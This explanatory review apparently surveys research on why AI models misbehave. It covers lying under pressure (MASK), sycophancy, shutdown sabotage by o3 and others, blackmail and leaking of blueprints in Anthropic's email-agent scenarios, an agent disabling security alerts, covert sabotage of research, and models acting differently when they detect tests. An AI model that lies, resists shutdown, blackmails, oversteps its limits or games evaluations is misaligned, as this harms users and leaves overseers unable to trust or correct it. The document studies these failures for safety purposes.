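| 4 percent | 4 percent | Inaccurate | Honest |
| 4 percent | 11.4 percent | Inaccurate | Lie |

An ordinary test of truthfulness would mark the third model wrong, and MASK attributes that error to ignorance. MASK classifies the fourth model as dishonest, even though the ordinary test would mark it right.

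The benchmark has 1,500 examples, with pressure prompts written by people. Another language model reads the answers and works out which position each one takes. The resulting labels agreed with human ones in 86.4 percent of a sample of 150, so small differences between models mean little. The results below are percentages of examples. For accuracy, an example counts as correct only if the model had a consistent belief and that belief was true:

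| Model | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs | Honest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 14.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 20.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 63.0 | 21.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 44.9 | 21.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 42.1 | 47.6 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 35.8 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

The rest of the time, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief, so a low lie rate doesn't mean a model usually told the truth. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied about equally often, but Claude told the truth more than twice as often.

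The ten-run results show that whether GPT-4o lied depended on something about the situation. If the chance of a lie had been 44.5 percent on every example in every run, GPT-4o would have lied at least once in ten runs on nearly all the examples. It did so on only 63 percent. Some prompts made it lie almost every time and others almost never.

### Is the model only playing a part?

Many of the pressure prompts give the model a role. One group privately gives the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. Another tests whether the model will produce misinformation when asked. A model that complies may be following instructions, as an actor does when speaking false lines.

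Ren and colleagues anticipated this and excluded obvious fiction and prompts that told the model outright to lie. They kept situations in which someone could use the output to mislead real people. The lies were also spread fairly evenly over the six groups of prompts, so requests for misinformation can't account for most of them. The researchers also followed up on GPT-4o's answers by taking it out of its role and asking whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

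This check rules out ignorance better than it rules out role-playing, because a model playing a role would also admit afterward that its statements were false. If the model is only obeying its role, a clear instruction to be honest should help. Ren and colleagues added such an instruction before the prompts of two small Llama 2 models, which raised the models' honesty scores by about 12 and 9 percentage points. Some of the lies therefore probably came from the models' uncertainty about what they were supposed to do, but many lies remained. The researchers also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest outcomes more tended to lie less, which suggests that the lies reflect something more general than the wording of the roles.

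How to diagnose the result depends on whose intention counts. A company that wants a flattering press statement may get what it asked for, while the developer who wanted an honest model does not. MASK is strong evidence that models knowingly make false statements, but weaker evidence that they do so to pursue an aim of their own.

### Models that give way to a user

Pressure can be as mild as a user asking "Are you sure?" To test whether a model abandons what it knows, researchers should count only questions it first answered correctly, since changing a wrong answer may be an improvement. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) does this with 42 small or inexpensive models that answer questions about images. After a correct answer, the user asks the model to reconsider, then expresses doubt, and finally suggests a plausible wrong answer. A model passes if it keeps its answer throughout.

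The results ranged from 1 percent for Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent for Qwen3-VL-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 8 percent of its correct answers. These models ran with their reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so the results may not hold for the same models with full reasoning.

On average, the models abandoned 20 percent of their correct answers at the first, mild request, before the user had suggested an alternative. They kept only 64 percent until the user proposed a wrong answer. When a model changed its answer at that point, it adopted the suggestion 86 percent of the time. Park and Kim therefore distinguish general instability from strict sycophancy, where the model adopts the user's false answer. If only strict sycophancy counts as a failure, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rises from 8 to 78 percent. But that score is too generous, because on most questions the model had already changed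 its answer and never received the suggestion.

Some early changes may reflect a lack of knowledge, since a correct first answer can be a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 70 percent right, and one in seven of those correct answers will be a guess. If it dropped every guess when challenged but kept the answers it knew, it would keep six in seven of its correct answers, a score of 86 percent. Guessing can therefore explain scores a little below 100, but not a score of 8.

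A user's doubt can also be a good reason to change an answer. If a model is 80 percent sure of answer A, and a user who is right 90 percent of the time says B, the only alternative, then B has a probability of about 69 percent. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to avoid this problem by separating pressure from evidence. A user who explains how a drug is absorbed provides evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure. They require two things of a model:

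π(· | *P*, *C*, *Q*) = π(· | ∅, *C*, *Q*)

π(· | *P*, *C*, *Q*) ≠ π(· | *P*, *C′*, *Q*)

Here π is the distribution of the model's answers, *Q* is the question, *P* is the pressure, ∅ means no pressure, and *C* and *C′* are texts containing opposite evidence. The first line requires the answers to stay the same when someone adds pressure. The second requires them to change when the evidence changes, so a model can't pass by never changing its answer.

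The first requirement is probably too strict, because a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence even without an explanation. But the requirement gives researchers a clear control, which is the model's own answer to the same question and text without the pressure. Mohsin and colleagues trained five small models with a reward that penalized the two faults separately. The models then gave way less often, including on an outside test with forms of pressure absent from the training, where one measure fell by up to 17 percentage points. This makes a basic inability to resist unlikely. But the training used 800 groups of examples, so it may have taught the models to resist, not just brought out a skill they already had.

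### Do more capable models hold up better?

A more capable model might understand rules better and so keep to them, or it might be better at finding reasons to break them. Sehwag and colleagues compared the models' rates under pressure with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that capability and safety under pressure are largely separate. With only 12 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.6, so the data don't rule out a relationship.

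Ren and colleagues tested more models and found a clearer pattern. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held correct beliefs more often (rank correlation 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). Part of the lower honesty comes from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't lie under their definition, so ignorance improves its honesty score. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 30 percent of the facts and lies on half of those, while a large one has beliefs on 90 percent and lies on 45 percent of those. The large model lies less often when it has a belief, but it lies on roughly 40 percent of all the facts, compared with 15 percent for the small model.

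When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between capability and honesty weakened. The correlation disappeared on the stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs. Greater capability clearly didn't make these models more honest, but the evidence that it made them less honest is modest.

Resistance to a doubting user doesn't follow accuracy either. Park and Kim found it nearly unrelated to any of the other skills they measured. In some model families, the larger versions gave in more often. The smallest Qwen3.5 model kept 81 percent of its correct answers, while the largest in the study, which was more accurate, kept only 42 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 mini kept 28 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5 mini. A weaker model may have an advantage here because the questions it gets right tend to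 be the easy ones. Comparing two models only on questions that both answered correctly would remove this advantage.

Most of these models are now old. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's replication, reports that most of seven newer models still follow the trend, but two are much more honest than it predicts and are also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures and doesn't name the models, so it shows at most that the trend has exceptions.

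In the most recent comparison, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran tests including PropensityBench, MASK and a pushback test on six smaller models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the three larger models misbehaved so rarely in the agentic tests that there was little variation to study. Current models may withstand pressure far better than those of 2025, but Blandfort and Pawar warn that the models may instead have recognized that they were being tested, which the experiments couldn't detect.

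Their main question was whether a model can predict its own conduct, and they found that it mostly cannot. When they described a situation and asked a model how often it would misbehave there, its answers had almost no correlation with what it did. On PropensityBench, the models understated their rate of misuse by 42 percentage points on average. The average behavior of other models predicted a model's conduct much better, with a correlation of 0.73 on MASK and 0.67 on the pushback test. To a large extent, the same situations lead different models to misbehave. An investigator who wants to know whether a failure could happen again will therefore learn more by testing similar models in the same situation than by asking the model that failed.

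### Could pressure make a model less competent?

A model under pressure might make more mistakes, as people do under stress, though for different reasons. Urgent messages take up space in its input and can distract it from the task or the rules. In PropensityBench, the forbidden tool is also easier to use, so a confused agent could use it without prioritizing the task over the rule. The agent's repeated attempts to use the safe tool are evidence against this, but they don't show that it was still attending to the warning when it switched.

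One control is to apply the same pressure to a task that offers no forbidden shortcut. Suppose a company's agent schedules deliveries and must not open customers' private files. When the files are out of reach, it completes 90 percent of schedules after neutral messages and 88 percent after threatening ones of the same length. When the files are within reach, it opens them in 2 percent of runs after neutral messages and 35 percent after threatening ones. The threats barely affect its scheduling, so confusion is a poor explanation for the violations. If its completion rate had fallen to 50 percent, the company couldn't tell whether the agent had disregarded the rule or lost track of it. To investigate, the company could copy the agent just before it opens a file and ask the copy which files it may open.

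The direction of the pressure can also help distinguish a model that merely gives way from one that the pressure confuses. If someone urges the model toward the answer that the evidence supports, the first should do no worse than usual, while the second should make more mistakes. The dataset of Mohsin and colleagues includes pressure both toward and away from the supported answer, because the user always asserts the same opinion while the accompanying text sometimes supports it and sometimes contradicts it.

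Existing results give some evidence against confusion. On a question with four options, a confused model that missed the right answer would pick the user's suggestion about one time in three. Park and Kim's models picked it 86 percent of the time, though not all of their questions were multiple-choice. GPT-4o could also usually identify its own lies later in the same conversation, so the pressure had not removed the relevant knowledge.

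It is harder to explain why models abandoned some answers as soon as a user mildly questioned them. No one had suggested an alternative, so the direction of the change does not help to explain it. The model may have been guessing, or it may have learned in training that a user who asks again wants a different answer. Asking each question several times in fresh conversations would help to separate these explanations, because a guess should vary between conversations. If a model gives the same correct answer ten times and still drops it when a user asks whether it is sure, it was probably not guessing.

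## Does the model have a wrong goal, or has it misread the situation?

A model that drops a correct answer when a user questions it may still know the answer but have misread what the user wants. Such mistakes can do more damage when a model controls tools. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a user told one of OpenAI's internal agents not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the order also covered monitoring notifications.

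A model may fail because it misread the situation, rather than because it lacks a skill or has a wrong goal. It may misjudge which of two instructions has priority, or mistake a real situation for a puzzle or a test. Researchers can check for this by correcting the misunderstanding and running the task again, but the result can be hard to interpret. The correction usually also makes the instruction stronger, which may restrain even a model with an unwanted goal. This problem is central to a dispute about models that resisted being shut down.

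### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In July 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported an experiment in which models solved simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Critics objected that the instructions contradicted each other, since a model can't finish its problems after the computer shuts down. Palisade tried clearer wording, which reduced the interference but didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of runs when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed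 the task".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were unsure which instruction came first. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to fetch problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that the next fetch would trigger a shutdown. To comply, Gemini had to fetch anyway and lose its chance to submit. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

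| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7 percent |
| Prompt says a shutdown may come and Gemini must comply | 84 percent |
| Prompt adds that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100 percent |
| Same, but Gemini will also be wiped and replaced | 100 percent |
| No advance mention, and the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100 percent |

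The team counted any action except an immediate fetch as a failure, including an attempt to save work, so the 7 percent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The prompts that gave shutdown priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested the same explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared its position to being in an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end early may be part of the game.

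Some of the failures didn't help the model complete the task. Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether because it thought this would allow the shutdown. A model looking for an excuse to finish the problems would be unlikely to make that mistake, so it is good evidence that Gemini was genuinely confused. In the final prompt, the team therefore also told Gemini to keep fetching.

Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The team did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and thought resistance could well return in a modified environment.

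### Resistance that remained

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97 percent of trials, despite being explicitly told not to interfere.

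This is consistent with DeepMind's result. A prompt can forbid interference but leave unclear whether the unfinished task still matters, and DeepMind found that Palisade's earlier clarified prompts worked less well than its own, even in DeepMind's environment. But the 97 percent figure shows that a plain prohibition can fail almost completely. To find out whether ambiguity explains that failure too, someone would have to test DeepMind's wording on the models and settings with the most resistance.

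Another of Palisade's findings counts against the idea that a clear ranking of instructions solves the problem. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, and OpenAI has said it trained o3 to rank developers' instructions above users' messages. Yet models consistently obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, a result Schlatter and colleagues call surprising. The models may have ranked the instructions wrongly, or they may have had a tendency to pursue the task that the ranking did not override.

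The evidence for a drive to survive is weaker. In its 2025 experiments, Palisade told models they would never run again after being shut down, and all the models it tested resisted shutdown more. Palisade thought the models had probably recognized the threat as fictional. A similar threat in DeepMind's tests made no difference once the prompt made the priorities clear.

One commenter on Palisade's 2025 report proposed that the models act as if a hidden grader were scoring the task, because their training worked that way. The commenter rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule, under which a model earns points for the user's task until it receives a shutdown notice, and then only for shutting down. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once. The behavior would improve whether the prompt cleared up a model's confusion about the rule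 or changed what earns points for a model that seeks them. The result therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, though only a model that seeks points has an objective its users did not intend.

### Is the reasoning harmless if an instruction can override it?

Readers of the DeepMind study disagreed about how reassuring it was. One commenter argued that the study missed the point of the experiments. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so researchers call it a convergent instrumental goal. On this view, the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and a clear instruction outweighed that reasoning without removing it. Developers can forbid one such goal by name, but they can't list them all. The commenter doubted that DeepMind's prompt would stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example.

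A member of the DeepMind team replied that a model may resist a shutdown because the shutdown would keep it from finishing its current task, or because training gave it a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The experiments fit the first explanation and gave little additional evidence for the second. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, developers can write limits into the prompt and give them priority, which would make the worst outcomes much easier to avoid.

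The commenter thought the danger could exist without a lasting tendency. If nearly every task goes better when nobody can interrupt it, models will reach the same conclusion in each new session. In the same discussion, someone asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. A defender of DeepMind's reading conceded that it would not, because the user's intent is unclear to a model in such an odd situation.

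DeepMind's explanation is the better diagnosis of its own experiments. But a ranking of instructions protects only against conflicts that someone foresaw, so the commenter's worry about unforeseen conflicts stands. To test for this problem, developers could tell an agent that human control comes before its task, without giving examples, and then revoke its password in one set of runs, cut its budget in another and hand its work to a colleague in a third. If the agent accepts all three, it has applied the general rule to cases nobody listed. If it works around them until the prompt names each one, naming shutdown in a prompt fixes very little.

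### Blackmail with and without a conflict

Unclear priorities are a less convincing explanation for blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic had 16 models from several developers each act as an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair.

Anthropic varied two features of this situation. In some versions, the system prompt gave the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, while the company was turning toward a global strategy. In others, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. The threat of replacement could also be present or absent. These are the blackmail rates for some of the models, in percent of 100 runs:

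| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict, so finding a secret was not enough to prompt blackmail. The models' reasons for blackmailing differed. GPT-4.1 stopped when it had no assigned goal, so it may have been giving that goal too much weight. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued without one, so an overly literal reading of an assigned goal can't explain its behavior. Models sometimes reasoned that they couldn't trust the claim that the replacement shared their priorities, and sometimes asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests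 and suspicion of the setup.

A goal conflict alone was also enough to make models leak documents. In a second scenario, a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential military blueprints. Anthropic made it clear that nobody would replace or restrict the model. Every model leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 percent for three others. Claude Opus 4's rate ranged from 2 to 84 percent depending on which of eight goals it had, and was lowest when the goal was to put ethical principles first.

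Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent, and leaking from 96 to 75 percent. DeepMind's objection is much less persuasive here. Although Anthropic did not tell the model that these instructions outranked its assigned goal, few people would think that a company's strategic goal permits blackmail. Several models also wrote that what they were about to do was unethical, which suggests that they had not overlooked the problem.

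The experiments provide little evidence of how often models would behave this way in actual use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenarios to bring out misbehavior in two Claude models, and had closed off the harmless alternatives. It conceded that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown may have prompted models to use it, much as readers expect a conspicuous detail in a story to matter later. One critic complained that Anthropic never explained what real situation the scenario represented, or how a model in that situation would receive similar messages.

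### "Real" and "test"

If models blackmailed because they took the scenario for a game, they should have done it more often when they said it was a test. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs under the threat of replacement, the answers and blackmail rates were:

| What Claude Opus 4 said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
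|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4 percent | 55.1 percent |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Neither | 13.8 percent | Not given |

Claude blackmailed more often when it said the scenario was real, which is evidence against the explanation that it thought it was playing a game. The difference also means that a test could understate the danger. Across all the runs in which Claude said whether the scenario was real, the blackmail rate was about 19 percent, only a third of the rate in the runs it called real.

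But Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random. Claude formed them while reasoning about the scenario, and the same reasoning may have led it both to call the situation real and to take the threat seriously. What it said may also not reflect what drove its behavior. Anthropic therefore says it can't be sure of its conclusions. A better experiment would randomly vary the evidence across runs about whether the emails were real, and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged.

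*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The press covered the scenario widely, though, so a newer model that does well on it may have learned to recognize it.

### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. On a test of skill, it may deliberately underperform or cheat.

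*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models saw 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone had built the interaction to see how a model would respond. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. A 2025 study found values of up to 0.83, but it used different records and questions, so the two studies do not give a clean trend.

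These scores show what models can recognize when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which model wrote the conversations being judged. Every judge found records written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than those written by other models, so judges can mistake a record's style for evidence of its origin.

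Awareness of being tested also shows up in models' reasoning and internal activity. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in its training and 80 percent later. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7, though a model may encode this distinction without using it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

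### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

Earlier findings conflict on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 percent, and another in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work on covert misbehavior in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

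The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

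The experimenter added the line, so this is better evidence of an effect than a comparison of what models said on their own. But the line also mentions that behavior matters, which may have reminded Fable 5.2 of the rules. Testing an equally long line that says the company's auditors review agents' behavior in live use would help to separate the effect of that reminder from the line's other effects. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

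Anthropic studied transcripts from safety audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined the transcripts, and another model scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high for 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the audit's results for it.

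The clearest example of a test that makes models look worse comes from OpenAI, whose researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57 to 84 percent of the test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 24 percent of the real sessions.

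The models' success apparently depended most on what they thought the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the test measured respect for warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for an attack. An investigator who saw only the failures might have concluded that these models disregard warnings. The wrong guess may have been more common in cases that were harder anyway, and the researchers say they matched the test cases with real ones only roughly.

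If tests are rare, even a model that is good at spotting them will often mistake real use for a test. Suppose a model correctly flags 80 percent of tests and wrongly flags 15 percent of real sessions, and that one session in 1,000 is a test. Only about 0.5 percent of the sessions it flags will be tests. If it is more careless when it suspects a test, nearly all of that carelessness will affect real users. A cybersecurity exercise can also be connected to the outside world, as it was when Claude models broke into the real systems described in Anthropic's assessment of four incidents. In its published principles, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to treat the consequences as possibly real.

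### What stated reasoning can show

In both the shutdown and the blackmail experiments, researchers relied partly on what models wrote before they acted. This reasoning is useful, but it may leave out or misstate what caused the behavior. DeepMind's team handled this problem well by testing what the reasoning suggested. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it was unsure about priorities, so the team predicted that a clearer prompt would help, and it did. The change in behavior is evidence that Gemini was unsure, even if its written reasoning is unreliable.

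Lynch and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2026 simulations of high-stakes work. To tell an ordinary mistake from the deliberate pursuit of a model's own goal, they asked what the model seemed to believe and what else it could have done, read its reasoning cautiously, and checked how its behavior changed in similar runs. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 runs, more than any other model, so it might have been playing along with what it took to be fiction. It interfered in seven of those 12 runs (58 percent) and four of the other eight (50 percent). With so few runs, this difference neither confirms nor rules out that explanation.

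The explanations models give afterward are no more dependable. Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and explain what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed the developer had told it to override the shutdown, when the instruction had been the opposite. It is impossible to tell from that explanation alone whether the model was lying or had garbled the instruction.

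A model's silence about its motive is also weak evidence, and it becomes weaker if models reveal their motives less often. Suppose a model with a wrong goal mentions that goal in 80 percent of runs, and a model that has misread its instructions never mentions such a goal. A run with no mention then favors misreading by 5 to 1. If the first model mentions its goal in only 30 percent of runs, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1.

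Disclosure seems to have declined in at least one important model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information. Investigators can therefore infer less from reasoning that looks innocent, and OpenAI calls for auditing methods that examine more than the reasoning. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The decline is therefore not a sign that Astra has worse aims.

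### Asking a model what it would do

If a model's stated reasoning is unreliable, asking about its tendencies may not help much, because models predict their own behavior poorly from a description of the situation alone. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the exact test questions, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior rose from 0.04 to 0.24. But when they asked the same model how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on those questions, its answers predicted its own behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had an even higher correlation with the model's behavior, at 0.35.

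A model's description of itself thus seems to draw on general knowledge of AI systems. It also tends to be favorable. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's claim that it would never do something harmful is therefore poor evidence that a failure was a misreading. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general where nobody can measure the behavior directly.

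A model predicted its own behavior somewhat better when shown its own record, but a different model that read the same record predicted that behavior more accurately. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own past behavior. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behavior before the training.

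## Can the failure be traced to what training rewarded?

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned their models on records of the models' behavior, which changed that behavior. This was a problem for their purposes, but deliberately changing a model's training is one of the best ways to find out why it fails. Many different goals, or many kinds of ignorance, could produce the same failure. If developers change one feature of the training, keep everything else the same and the failure disappears, they have good evidence that this feature helped to cause it.

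The developers of the agent that skips backups suspect that no database ever crashed during its training, so making backups never improved its score. To test this, they train two new copies from the same starting point for the same length of time, but let the database crash in 2 percent of one copy's episodes. If only that copy makes backups on unfamiliar systems, the lack of crashes in training caused the failure. The developers still need to check that the copy trained without crashes can make a backup when told to. If it can't, the other copy may have gained a missing skill with no change in its objective.

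### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The reward was correct, but an agent that looked for the coin and one that just ran to the right would score the same. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

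They then trained a series of agents, randomizing the coin's position in a different share of levels for each. Randomizing just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers separately counted agents that died or got stuck, which had failed in capability, and agents that missed the coin but reached the end, which had pursued the wrong goal. An agent that ignores coins will still sometimes bump into them, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

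The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run to the right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The training method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to and so guides the learning of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part that acts had therefore learned different wrong things from the same correct rewards.

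The critic's indifference also makes the diagnosis less certain, because an agent that never had to look for a coin may not have learned to recognize one as a target. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its path τ through the new environment satisfies

*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device)

The left side is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, and the right side is its probability averaged over fixed routines that pursue nothing. The researchers could calculate both in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was above 0.99 for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires an assumption about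 which goals are likely to begin with.

The 2 percent experiment shows that the lack of variety in training caused the failure. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal. The experiment does not show that the original CoinRun agent was capable of this, because the researchers trained new agents instead of briefly tuning the old one.

A little variety in training isn't always enough. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, presumably because going there brought them close to the cheese.

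### When the agent's own success changes the situation

In Monster Gridworld, a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact and is then used up. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

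The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it a point. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The 100-step episodes were long enough to include times without monsters, when collecting shields wastes effort. The first agent's failure was probably not due to a missing skill, because it had already collected apples in training.

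A 25-step test would not have revealed this problem, because the agent's own success created the new situation. A second game shows how such a shift can do permanent damage. An agent that keeps learning as it plays earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the trees could not grow back whatever it learned afterward.

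### Searching for the situations that are missing

In these games, the researchers knew which situation was missing from training, but developers usually don't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method that looks for these missing situations automatically.

The paper defines a proxy as a goal that usually calls for the same behavior as the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. It is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy scores more than *C* below the best possible on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

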